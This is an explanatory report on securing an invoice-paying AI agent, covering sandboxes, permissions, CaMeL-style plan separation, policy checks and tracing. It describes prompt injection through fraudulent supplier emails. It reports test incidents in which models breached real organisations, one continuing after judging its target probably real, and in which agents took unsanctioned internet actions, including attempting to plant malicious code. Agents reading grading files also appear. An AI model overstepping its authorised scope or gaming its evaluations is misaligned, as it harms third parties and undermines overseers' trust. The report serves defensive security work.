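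The company's sandbox lets the agent connect to four destinations besides the model. In the drawing below, an arrow from one item to another means that the first can act on or fetch from the second. The agent can reach anything that a chain of arrows leads to, however long the chain.

```
payment agent
  |
  +--> mail server --------> anyone with an email address
  |
  +--> order database -----> suppliers' web portal
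  |
  +--> payment software ---> bank ---> any bank account
  |
  +--> package server -----> the whole internet
```

On request, the mail server sends messages to anyone and the payment software contacts the bank, so the agent can use both paths from the start unless the company closes them. The order database copies order details to the suppliers' portal every night. An agent that can only read the database cannot use this path, but one with permission to correct an order could publish text on the portal. The package server is an in-house machine that downloads add-on software for the agent's programs. It should fetch nothing else, so the agent could reach the rest of the internet through it only if the server had a flaw.

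Security engineers have long known this problem from ordinary software, but an agent can reason about how to exploit the services open to it (InfoQ, 2026). A package server with an obscure flaw might be safe for years when used by a program that only downloads the same twelve files, but an agent stuck on a task may look for another way to use the server.

Each entry therefore adds risk. If every permitted service had an independent 1% chance of a flaw that the agent could exploit, the chance of at least one such flaw would be about 4% for a list of four and 63% for a list of 100. GitLab's sandbox has an optional list of recommended destinations with more than 100 addresses. Many belong to the same few operators, so the number of independent services is smaller. But some are public storage services where anyone can open an account, and data can leave through those even if they have no flaw.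 GitLab warns of this and leaves the list off by default.

GitLab proposes four remedies for package servers and similar intermediaries. Operators should block functions that an ordinary client doesn't need, such as administration, and let the server connect only to the software sources it uses. They should also watch it for unusual behaviour, which is fairly easy because normal downloads are short and repetitive. If an untrusted program can reach an internal service, operators should secure that service as if it faced the public internet.

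The company can review every path in the drawing the same way. It can install the add-on software in the master copy of the virtual machine and remove the path to the package server, which the agent no longer needs. It can give the agent a receive-only mailbox and read-only access to the orders. The path to the bank has to stay, but the payment software can refuse payments to any account that is not in the supplier register.

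### Sandboxes that fail open

All of this assumes that the sandbox is running. According to GitLab's documentation, the sandbox needs certain software on the customer's server and permission to set up the isolation. If either was missing, GitLab's system ran the agent anyway, with no file or network limits, and put a warning in the job's log. The agent could then contact any destination the server could reach, regardless of the customer's allowlist.

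This is called failing open, the opposite of failing closed. GitLab chose it deliberately so that a problem with the sandbox would not stop its customers' work. Somebody will complain within the hour if a job stops, but an unprotected job that finishes normally can go unnoticed, because the only sign of the problem is in a log that nobody has a reason to open. GitLab concedes in a guide to testing the sandbox that an agent's run can succeed and still be unprotected.

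GitLab made the sandbox generally available in version 18.8, and in version 19.6 it added a setting that makes the job fail if the sandbox cannot start. An administrator has to turn this setting on, after which it applies to every project in the group and individual projects cannot switch it off. GitLab still does not guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own system image or set-up commands, because the check relies on software that those projects control. For jobs that may run without the sandbox, GitLab advises a separate firewall where they run, which works whether or not the sandbox has started.

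Another part of the same platform fails closed. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent gets no tools at all if the service that looks up its tool rules has a persistent error. This doesn't protect against missing rules, because the agent may always use a tool that nobody has set a rule for.

For the payment agent, skipping a batch is clearly better than running it unprotected. Skipping it makes fifty suppliers wait until an engineer fixes the fault, while running it unprotected opens strangers' files on a machine with access to the company's money. The harness can also test the boundary before each batch by trying to contact an outside address that the network rules should block, and stop if it gets an answer.

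### Missing network boundaries in tests of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a failure that such a test might well have caught. The outside firm Irregular had been running security exercises in which Claude models searched a simulated network for a piece of secret data. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the test machines a live connection that neither company knew about, according to Anthropic's statement in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Models gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three real organisations.

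Anthropic did not notice the missing network boundary until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, involved a breach, the earliest in April. A missing network boundary can therefore have no visible effect in thousands of runs. Two of the three organisations attacked had also noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

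Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic called the events closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about their surroundings. This is a fair account of the cause, but the models behaved inconsistently once they had reason to doubt that information. One stopped when it concluded that its target was a real system outside the exercise. Another continued after recognising that its target was probably real, in some cases reasoning that the company must still be part of the exercise. A barrier outside the model would have given the same result in both cases.

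Anthropic resumed external cyber tests at the end of August. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that the company now requires firms testing models with reduced cyber safeguards to use isolated systems with no internet access by default. The firms must check those systems before a test begins and monitor the models throughout.

AISI deliberately left the network boundary open in the tests that led to the security alert of 28 July. It was comparing two simulated networks and wanted to measure the most that each model could do, so it let the agents download tools from the internet as a human attacker would. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them, but there was no comparable barrier between the agents and systems outside AISI.

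Of 122 runs, ten included unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in all. The figures that AISI published give the following distribution.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it. Mythos 5's rate of one run in five is a poor estimate of its rate elsewhere, because AISI had disabled the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The runs also influenced one another, because later agents found and used accounts and files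 that an earlier agent had left online.

AISI explained that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. The company could make the same mistake by upgrading the payment agent's model but keeping the sandbox it designed for the old one.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes before resuming most of its work around 1 October. AISI tightened its controls on internet access, which now needs a justification for each test. It added monitoring during tests, because the alert in July had come from general security software up to three days after the behaviour began. It also reviewed its test designs, including whether agents can solve each task by the intended route.

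### Whether better sandboxes would be enough

A TechRadar article argues that talk of AI systems escaping is a distraction, that many sandboxes are badly built, and that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. The other 2026 cases give this argument considerable support. Anthropic's setup lacked a network boundary by accident and AISI's lacked one by choice, so no model had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet.

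Research on popular agents also partly supports him. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, Nanobot and two agents designed with more attention to security. Several of the protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents enforced their file rules at the same privilege level as the part that processes incoming text, so they lacked a separation that operating systems introduced long ago. The researchers conclude that well-known operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses.

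But good isolation may be harder to build than this suggests. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with a specialist security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The conditions favoured the models, because their cyber safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The router mistake also shows that specialists who set out to build strong boundaries can still leave an error in one.

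A whole company network is also much harder to secure than a sandbox for one agent. Zero Energy had three separate administrative domains, each with many services. The payment agent's virtual machine needs almost none of that, so its builders have fewer places to make a mistake. The result is a reason to keep sandboxes small and to prefer removing a connection to guarding it, but it does not show that current models can break out of a simple, well-configured virtual machine.

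The better objection to relying on isolation is that a useful agent needs some access beyond its isolated environment. AISI let its agents keep internet access because they needed tools from the internet. Pirch and colleagues found that some of what agents do remains insecure by design, however well the surrounding system separates its parts. All four agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. NVIDIA's guidance expressly excludes harm from inaccurate or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility.

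That excluded harm is the main one for the payment agent. The company could run the agent on a virtual machine with no network device, block every read outside the workspace and delete everything after each batch. The agent would still receive suppliers' emails and hand over payment requests, which is all a fraudster with a false account number needs. The sandbox would keep the attack away from the payroll and customer records, but it would let the false payment request through because the agent can't do its job if payment requests are blocked.

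## How the agent gets data and permissions

Once a false payment request has left the sandbox, three things determine whether the payment software accepts it: whose authority the agent is using, what its login allows and where the account number came from. These also determine which orders and documents the agent can read.

### One request, from email to payment

Suppose the clerk starts a batch on Monday morning, and the first email contains an invoice for order 4711 from a supplier called Brandt. A carefully designed system might handle it in the following steps, adapted from OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026).

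1. The clerk logs in as she does for any other program. The harness opens a task, "pay today's invoices for the machinery division", and receives a token for it. The token is a piece of signed data that names the clerk, the agent and the purpose.
2. The model reads Brandt's email and requests order 4711. Its request is plain text and contains no password.
3. The harness exchanges the token for a credential, in this case a temporary key. The key only allows reading in the order database, and it expires after ten minutes.
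4. The order database checks the key and whether this clerk and this agent may see this order. If so, it returns the order.
5. The harness removes fields that the task doesn't need, such as the buyer's notes on rival bids. It adds the rest to the model's context, which is the text the model works from.
6. The model compares the figures and requests a payment. The harness obtains a second key, valid only for entering payments, and the payment software makes its own check before accepting the request.

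The agent has its own identity throughout, linked to the clerk's but separate. If it used her login, the company's records would not show which of them had entered a payment, and nobody could block the agent without locking her out too.

The keys should stay out of the model's context because anything there can turn up in the model's output, and hidden instructions in an email might get the agent to send a key to a stranger. They should also stay out of the sandbox, since a program the model writes could read them from a file. The harness, or a separate program outside the sandbox, can attach the key after the model makes its request.

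As with the temporary login for each batch, expiry protects against a stolen key, but it does less to limit the agent, which can enter many payments in ten minutes. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent and withdrawing its authority are separate steps. Ending the batch may leave a valid key with another service, and cancelling the key does not undo work already in progress, so the engineer needs a way to end the batch and a way to cancel the key.

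### Whose permissions apply

The permissions for each request should follow a simple rule:

```
effective access = what the user may do
                 ∩ what the agent may do
                 ∩ what the task needs
```

The sign ∩ means intersection, so the system allows an action only if it appears in all three sets. Companies usually have records of what their staff and programs may do, but few have had to write down what a task needs. OpenAI's guide shows why that matters with its own example, an invoice agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody has asked it to commit the company to a contract.

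It is simpler to give the agent one service account (a login for programs) with every permission any of its users might need. The table compares the two arrangements for four requests.

| Request | Clerk may | Agent may | Task needs it | Intersection | Shared service account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read order 4711 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Look up another division's prices for the clerk | No | Yes | Yes | Refused | Allowed |
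| Change Brandt's bank details to pay its invoice | Yes | No | Yes | Refused | Allowed |
| Pay an order outside today's batch | Yes | Yes | No | Refused | Allowed |

Security engineers call the fault in the last column the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program that acts for other people using its own authority, and it is confused when it uses that authority for somebody who lacks it. When the clerk asks for the other division's prices, the database receives a valid login with permission to read them and cannot detect that the clerk is behind the request. Nobody has broken in, and every component has worked as configured. A fraudster gains even more than the clerk, because he has no permissions at the company until he uses an email to get the agent to use the shared account for him.

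The rule requires a user, and a batch that starts automatically at 2 a.m. doesn't have one, so the company has to name a role whose permissions apply. It should create a narrow role for this purpose. Using the finance director's permissions would be convenient, but they are too broad.

Even a correct intersection does not stop the fraud in this example. The clerk and the agent are both allowed to enter payments, and the task is to pay Brandt. Only the account number is wrong, so catching the fraud requires checking the contents of the request.

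### Filtering before the model reads

When an invoice refers to terms that are not in the order, the agent searches the company's documents. A search program finds the passages that match best and adds them to the model's context. It should first check which documents the clerk may open, and search only those.

Filtering out passages before they enter the model's context works better than telling the model not to reveal salaries or board papers, because once a passage is in the context, it stays out of the answer only if the model follows that instruction.

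The order of the steps also affects the quality of the results. If the program picks the ten best matches and then removes nine that the clerk isn't allowed to see, the agent gets only one document, even though dozens of permitted ones may have ranked just below the top ten.

Search programs usually work from an index, a prepared copy of the documents and their access rules, which can be out of date. If the personnel department closes a folder at nine in the morning and the index updates at midnight, the agent can read the folder for another 15 hours. Checking permissions again with the original system, just before the text goes to the model, prevents this. A summary of ten documents should carry the restrictions of all ten, because otherwise it could reveal the contents of restricted documents to people who aren't allowed to read them.

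None of this removes hidden instructions. The clerk has every right to open Brandt's emails, including one that a fraudster wrote in Brandt's name.

### Checks on each tool call

A policy check is an ordinary program that runs between the model's request and the tool. It receives the name of the tool, the details of the request and the identities behind it. The program, not the model, then decides whether to allow the call, refuse it or refer it to a person.

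For the payment agent, the company might write four rules:

- The account is the one in the supplier register.
- The amount matches an open order from that supplier.
- Nobody has paid the order before.
- The day's payments stay below a fixed total.

The register check alone would miss duplicate and inflated invoices, but the second and third rules stop most of them. The last rule needs a running count, because fifty small payments can each look harmless.

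OpenAI advises placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. Rules enforced in the harness would not apply to a program the model had written, so the payment software should enforce them on every request.

Agents that operate scientific instruments present the same problem, with the added risk of damage to hardware. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on agents in use at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The facility's control system represents each reading or setting, such as a motor's position, as a named channel. The paper recommends putting a gateway between the agents and the control system. The gateway would make a chosen list of channels read-only and accept new values only on the channels that a particular workflow needs.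 It could also log and rate-limit the agents' traffic.

This restriction is better than a rule in the harness because it holds whichever harness or script is running, and no change to the agent's code can lift it. This is advice from practitioners, not a measured result. It is easy to apply at the company, whose agent reads hundreds of orders but needs to write in only one place.

Some of the facility's tools already separate reading from writing. One tool server lets an agent read an instrument at any time, but sends every change through the single slot in which experiments run, so the control software rejects changes during a measurement. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't detect commands that reach the motors by another route. The server also has no approval step of its own, so if the harness lacks one too, hardware will move without review. In another system, five specialised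 agents share 60 tools, but each can use only those for its own work. The agent that moves motors, for example, has no tool for overwriting files.

Rules for single calls can fail to prevent harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this weakness in general terms. For example, reading an order and replying to a supplier are each harmless alone, but an agent that does both can send Brandt's prices to a competitor.

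### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) identifies the most dangerous combination of agent capabilities: reading private data, taking in content that an attacker may have written, and communicating with the outside. An attacker can then use that content to instruct the agent what to fetch and where to send it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors mostly fixed the vulnerabilities by closing the channel through which data could be sent out.

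That route can be hard to recognise. A tool that loads an image from a web address can send data out in that address, and so can a link the agent shows to a user. Network rules block some of these routes, but a company that connects several tools may not notice that together they complete the trifecta.

Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks. If fraudulent emails were a random sample, such a filter would let through ten of the 200 the company receives each year, and a model that follows one in a hundred would make a wrong payment about once in ten years. But a fraudster who can send as many emails as he likes will reword them until one passes the filter and works on the model, and will then use that one. Willison's objection is a sound reason not to rely on the filter alone, though it is no reason to leave the filter out.

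Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Willison's version concerns the theft of data. Meta's last property also covers changes, such as payments. The payment agent has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it may not run without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

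The company could instead remove one property. It could accept invoices only through a portal where suppliers log in, which keeps out strangers but not someone who has taken over Brandt's account. It could have the agent only draft payments, which the clerk would then enter. Removing the agent's access to the company's systems would also be safe, but the agent could not do its work without it.

Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration during a session, as long as an attack cannot get from hostile text through the sensitive system to a harmful action. For example, the agent might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then switch permanently to working on internal systems with outside communication turned off.

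The rule is useful mostly because it is easy to apply in a design meeting. It is also crude, since it treats a €5 payment the same as a €5 million one. Meta says that the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. It also says that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta expects the rule to suit some useful agents badly, especially those that work in the background with no one available to approve their actions.

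### Separating the plan from the email

Splitting the work into two sessions seems to solve the problem. One session reads the email and fills in a form with the order number and the amount. The other never sees the email and uses the form to make the payment. Willison (2023) proposed this kind of division between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results only by name, such as "summary 1", and never reads them.

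This protects the plan, but the attacker may still control the values in the form. If the form has a field for a bank account number and the model that fills it in is deceived, it enters the wrong number and the other model pays that account.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a check on where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. Applied to the payment agent, it works like this:

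1. The clerk writes, "Pay Brandt's latest invoice if it matches the order." The privileged model, or planner, receives this sentence and a list of tools, but no emails.
2. The planner writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
3. An interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out other programs line by line, runs the plan. It fetches the email and stores it under a name. The planner does not see the contents.
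4. The quarantined model, or reader, extracts the order number and the total in a fixed format. It can't call tools.
5. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
6. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the call and the tags and returns a decision with a reason. For an unfamiliar recipient, it can ask the user.

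The plan might look like this:

```
email   = latest_email(sender="Brandt")
invoice = reader("order number and total", email)
order   = get_order(invoice.number, supplier="Brandt")

if invoice.total == order.total:
    enter_payment(account=register["Brandt"],
                  amount=order.total)
```

Suppose the email contains hidden text about a new bank account. The planner wrote the program before anyone opened the email, and the program never takes an account number from the email. The hidden text may still deceive the reader, but the reader can at worst return a false order number or total.

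Writing the policy is the hard part. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) gives the example of a rule that no money may go out if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. Under strict inheritance, this rule would block every invoice the company receives, even though the plan above takes the account from the register and the amount from the order. The interpreter found the order by using a number from the email, so the order carries the email's tag.

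Somebody therefore has to decide that an order from the company's own database counts as trusted, however the agent looked it up. Researchers call this endorsement. It is reasonable here because the remaining damage is small. A fraudster could choose which of Brandt's open orders the company pays, but the money would still go to Brandt. Endorsing an account number from an email would defeat the purpose of the system.

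The policy functions also check one call at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule about a whole run, such as that every payment the agent puts on hold must reach a clerk before the batch ends. CaMeLoT adds a check of the complete plan before any tool runs. It translates the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and tests each rule against them. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planner as a counterexample, and the planner tries again. The translation simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

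CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to a group of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a planted instruction could still divert a system of three agents, each with CaMeL. One agent passed untrusted text to another as part of a request, and the second agent treated the request as an instruction from its user. The paper's remedy is to send instructions and untrusted values separately, with the tags attached.

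Implementation can also fail. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found cases in which CaMeL loses track of a value's origin, for instance when a plan inserts untrusted text into a longer string. They built an alternative whose interpreter has a machine-checked proof that this cannot happen. The proof assumes that the developer has labelled the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

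### What tight limits cost

Developers often object that an agent under such restrictions can't do anything useful. Measurements partly support them. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with two models on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated office work. Each model attempted every task three times. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 attempts (37.5%) with each model. With the checks off, it completed about twice as many.

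Garby and colleagues report a similar drop in completed tasks for TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules by other means. In a simulated workplace chat, TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

On this benchmark, the checks added little protection to make up for that loss. Of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, 97 needed an action that would never appear in the plan, so separating the planner from the reader was generally enough to defeat them. In the other 47, the plan already contained the action the attacker wanted, such as sending money. With one of the models and the checks off, CaMeL still resisted 138 of 141 attacks of this kind. On those figures, turning the checks on halved the work completed and stopped about 2% of the harder attacks. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and a fraudster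 who knew how the system worked would target the values in the plan, which only the checks can protect.

Unlike the figures above, a study by Peters-Gill and colleagues compares CaMeL with undefended agents. It tested five models, both with CaMeL in each agent and with an extended version for groups of agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with the extended version. The extended version completed fewer tasks than undefended agents did, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest. The researchers had switched off all rules about data, so this loss came only from separating the plan from the email. The two studies suggest that, with a strong model, this separation now reduces task completion only slightly, and that strict rules about data reduce it more.

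Much of that loss comes from tasks that are dangerous in themselves. TypeGuard's developers observed that many benchmark tasks involve data flows that no secure policy would permit. With endorsement, Garby and colleagues' agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks replaced a file in the same task, where the user had asked the agent to read the file and make whatever payment it specified. Tracking where data came from cannot help when the user has told the agent to obey the document, and a company that asks its agent to "pay the invoices in the mailbox" is doing nearly the same thing.

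A refused task isn't always lost, because the clerk can still do it. Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a month and each takes her six minutes, or 100 hours in total. If the benchmark's proportions held, an agent with strict checks would save her 37.5 hours a month, and one without them would save her 75. At €40 an hour, the difference is €18,000 a year. The unprotected payment agent lost €80,000 a year to fraud, so even blunt rules would pay for themselves. The four rules for the payment software should cost far less, because they are specific to the job and block few genuine invoices.

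The objection is stronger for a general assistant, whose tasks nobody can list in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This restriction makes a general assistant less useful but hardly affects an agent that pays invoices. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings to the model's instructions. OpenAI's guide warns that users may respond to obstructive controls by moving to tools that nobody supervises.

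It is unclear how many companies used designs like CaMeL in 2026. The results from Garby, Peters-Gill and *ToolFence* all come from benchmarks, not from systems in daily use. OpenAI's guide of August 2026 recommends separate identities, short-lived credentials and checks at the affected system, but it does not call for dividing the work between a planner and a reader. It also notes that many of the standards underlying the measures it recommends are still being adapted to agents.

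## Recording what the system does

Even a company with all these checks will sometimes pay the wrong account and may not find out for weeks. It then has to reconstruct what happened from its records. The basic record is the trace, an ordered log of one agent run with its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. Observability is how well someone outside the system can use such records to work out what the system did and why.

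### The trace of a wrong payment

Suppose Brandt calls in December to ask why order 4711 is still unpaid. The company's books show that €38,200 went to Brandt on a Monday in November. The engineer looks up the payment and finds this trace, shortened here:

```
run 0031   payment agent 4.2, for the clerk, machinery division
model      requested: "latest"    answered: version of 14 September

09:02:09   handoff        from purchasing agent, run 0219:
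                          "order 4711 is ready to pay"
09:02:11   input          email 88123 from Brandt, invoice for 4711
09:02:14   tool call      get_order(4711)
09:02:14   result         €38,200, open
09:02:15   tool call      get_account("Brandt")
09:02:15   result         account ending 5530, register entry version 7
09:02:19   tool call      enter_payment(€38,200, account ending 5530)
09:02:19   policy check   refer to a person: above €25,000
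09:10:42   approval       clerk; screen showed supplier and amount
09:10:43   result         payment 8817 in the queue
09:10:43   state change   order 4711: open -> paid
```

Each field answers a different question.

| Field | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Run and agent identifiers | Which agent made the payment, and for whom? | The payment agent, for the clerk |
| Model version | Had the model changed since the company tested it? | No |
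| Input | What had the agent read? | A genuine invoice without hidden text |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Where did the account number come from? | Version 7 of Brandt's entry in the supplier register |
| Approval | Who allowed the payment, and what did she see? | The clerk, who saw no account number |
| Handoff | Was another agent involved? | The purchasing agent, in run 0219 |
| Change of state | What does the company have to correct? | Order 4711, which is marked as paid |

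The payment agent worked as designed. The trace of run 0219 shows that the purchasing agent had changed Brandt's account number the Friday before, after reading a fraudulent email. A search for other runs that used version 7 of the entry finds two more payments to the same account.

If the harness had logged only that each call succeeded, the engineer would have had no account number to follow. If it had logged the number but not the version of the register entry, he would have compared the payment with the register, found that they matched, and perhaps closed the case. The approval entry is useful because it records what was on the clerk's screen. The company can now add a warning for new account numbers.

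### OpenTelemetry's common format

The engineer could follow the fraud from one agent to the other because both harnesses used the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records software produces, is developing shared names for AI systems. Its traces consist of spans, each describing one operation from start to finish. A span can contain other spans, so the span for an agent's run contains the spans for its model calls, tool calls and searches.

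OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets different requirement levels for the fields that software records about an agent's run. Software must always record the type of operation and the model's provider. It must also record the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the data source and the requested model where these apply and are available. Recording the name of the model that answered is only recommended, although it matters to a company that requests "latest". Software records the messages to and from the model, including earlier tool calls and their results, only if somebody turns this on.

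A company that keeps the default settings may therefore learn that the payment agent ran on Monday morning but not what the invoice contained. The record of an agent's run also has no fields for a person's approval or a change in another system, so the company has to add its own.

The OpenTelemetry conventions for AI are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and later versions added fields for tool calls and searches. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the AI conventions to a separate repository so they could develop at their own pace. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that on 21 August the new repository still had no official release and marked the conventions as "Development".

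This is a nuisance, but not much of a reason to wait. OpenTelemetry tells existing software not to switch to newer names by default, so two of the company's agents may label the same fact differently, and a search for one label will miss records that use the other. The company can reduce the problem by using one version of the names for all its agents and converting old records when it upgrades.

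Analysis tools can also be stricter than the conventions. Honeycomb, which sells software for searching such records, requires a conversation identifier on every span and asks for a unique name for each agent. If both agents had been called "assistant", the engineer would have had trouble telling which one changed the register.

### Who writes the record

A model can describe its own work in its reasoning, its notes or a closing summary. These descriptions may explain why it chose a step, but they can be wrong, and hidden instructions in an email it reads can make it leave something out.

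The harness records the calls that pass through it, whether or not the model mentions them, but its record is less detailed when a call starts a program. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a helper script that sends the user's private login keys to an outside server and then does the job the agent ran it to do. The harness's log contains one command that finished without an error.

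The operating system's log shows the script opening a key file and connecting to the server. To do either, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. A log of these calls covers every program the agent starts, as operating-system sandbox limits do, and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. This makes records from the operating system and the network the most reliable evidence of what happened on a machine.

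Records of an agent's actions also reveal harm that a reviewer would miss if they saw only a correct answer. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public website without authorisation. The agent already had the right data on its own machine, but it needed a web address to cite.

But system calls would not have solved the Brandt case. They would show that the harness contacted the payment software, as it does every Monday, but encryption would hide the account number. For payments, the payment software and the bank keep the independent records. The harness's trace is still needed to connect those records to the email, the order and the approval.

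### AgentSpy

Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy to collect this independent evidence. It runs an agent in a fresh microVM and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program the agent starts. To keep the log manageable, it leaves out frequent calls that name no file, program or host. Recording begins after set-up and ends before AgentSpy copies out the results, so neither step counts as the agent's behaviour.

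One analysis reduces each run to the commands it ran, the files it used and the hosts it contacted. It then compares runs of the same task. For each of these categories, AgentSpy calculates what share of the activity went to each item, then applies this formula:

```
similarity = sum of the smaller shares / sum of the larger shares
```

For example, half of the payment agent's connections may normally go to the order database and half to the payment software. In another batch, each gets 45% and an unknown server gets 10%. The smaller of the two shares for each host add up to 0.9 and the larger ones to 1.1, so the similarity for hosts is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If the commands and files are identical, the average over the three categories is about 0.94.

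In the tests, when one of the models ran the same task three times, the runs had an average similarity of only 0.60. A score of 0.94 would therefore not draw attention to the unknown server. The measure detects a change in an agent's approach better than it detects a single bad connection.

AgentSpy uses fixed rules to detect bad connections. A single system call triggers an alert if a program uses it to read passwords or private keys, change files outside the workspace, run software from an untrusted place, gain extra privileges or contact a host that is not on the task's list.

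The researchers ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on these and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 (18%), which the test results alone did not reveal. In six of the 16, the agent had read the files used for grading. Even an unrequested web search counted as unrelated activity, so the 18% is not a rate of misconduct.

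The test of the security rules used another model and one example from each of five types of attack. In each example, the harmful action was in a script that came with an add-on. Each example ran five times with an instruction to use the script and five times without that instruction.

| | Runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent carried out the attack | 18 | 14 |
| Agent received the instruction but did not carry out the attack | 7 | 0 |
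| No instruction | 25 | 0 |

AgentSpy caught every completed attack of four types and none of the fifth, in which the script changed a setting inside the permitted workspace. That change would cause harm only later, if the agent sent its work to the attacker's address. The overall detection rate of 78% therefore depends on the mix of attacks, and someone who knew the rules could choose the fifth type.

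All the tests used one harness, Codex. Recording did not measurably slow the agents, but ten runs per condition could have revealed only a large slowdown. AgentSpy also relies on the operating system and the harness being sound. It records inside the virtual machine, so a program that took over that machine's kernel might falsify the log. The company could still use such a tool to test an add-on in isolation before giving it to the payment agent.

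### Agents missing from the inventory

A company can't search the traces of an agent it doesn't know about. If a purchasing employee has written a script that sends supplier emails to a model and runs the commands it returns, the script's activity won't appear in the company's traces. An inventory of agents should list each one's owner, model and permissions, and where its records are stored.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies how to find unapproved agents on Windows computers. This is difficult because an agent behaves much like ordinary software. A program that installs software packages, for example, also holds a connection to an outside service and runs commands. A detector that looks only at behaviour cannot distinguish an agent from what the paper calls its behavioural twin, a program that does exactly what the agent does but talks to a service without AI.

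Their own program, Agent Detector, therefore looks for connections to known model services and then checks whether the connected program also runs commands. It also uses evidence from settings, installed software and the computer's history. They tested it against three simpler rules on 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs, three of which behave like agents. The table counts a detection if it occurred in at least three of five runs.

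| Rule | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The program has the name of a known AI tool | 0 | 0 |
| A script or similar program has a web connection and runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Any program has a web connection and runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

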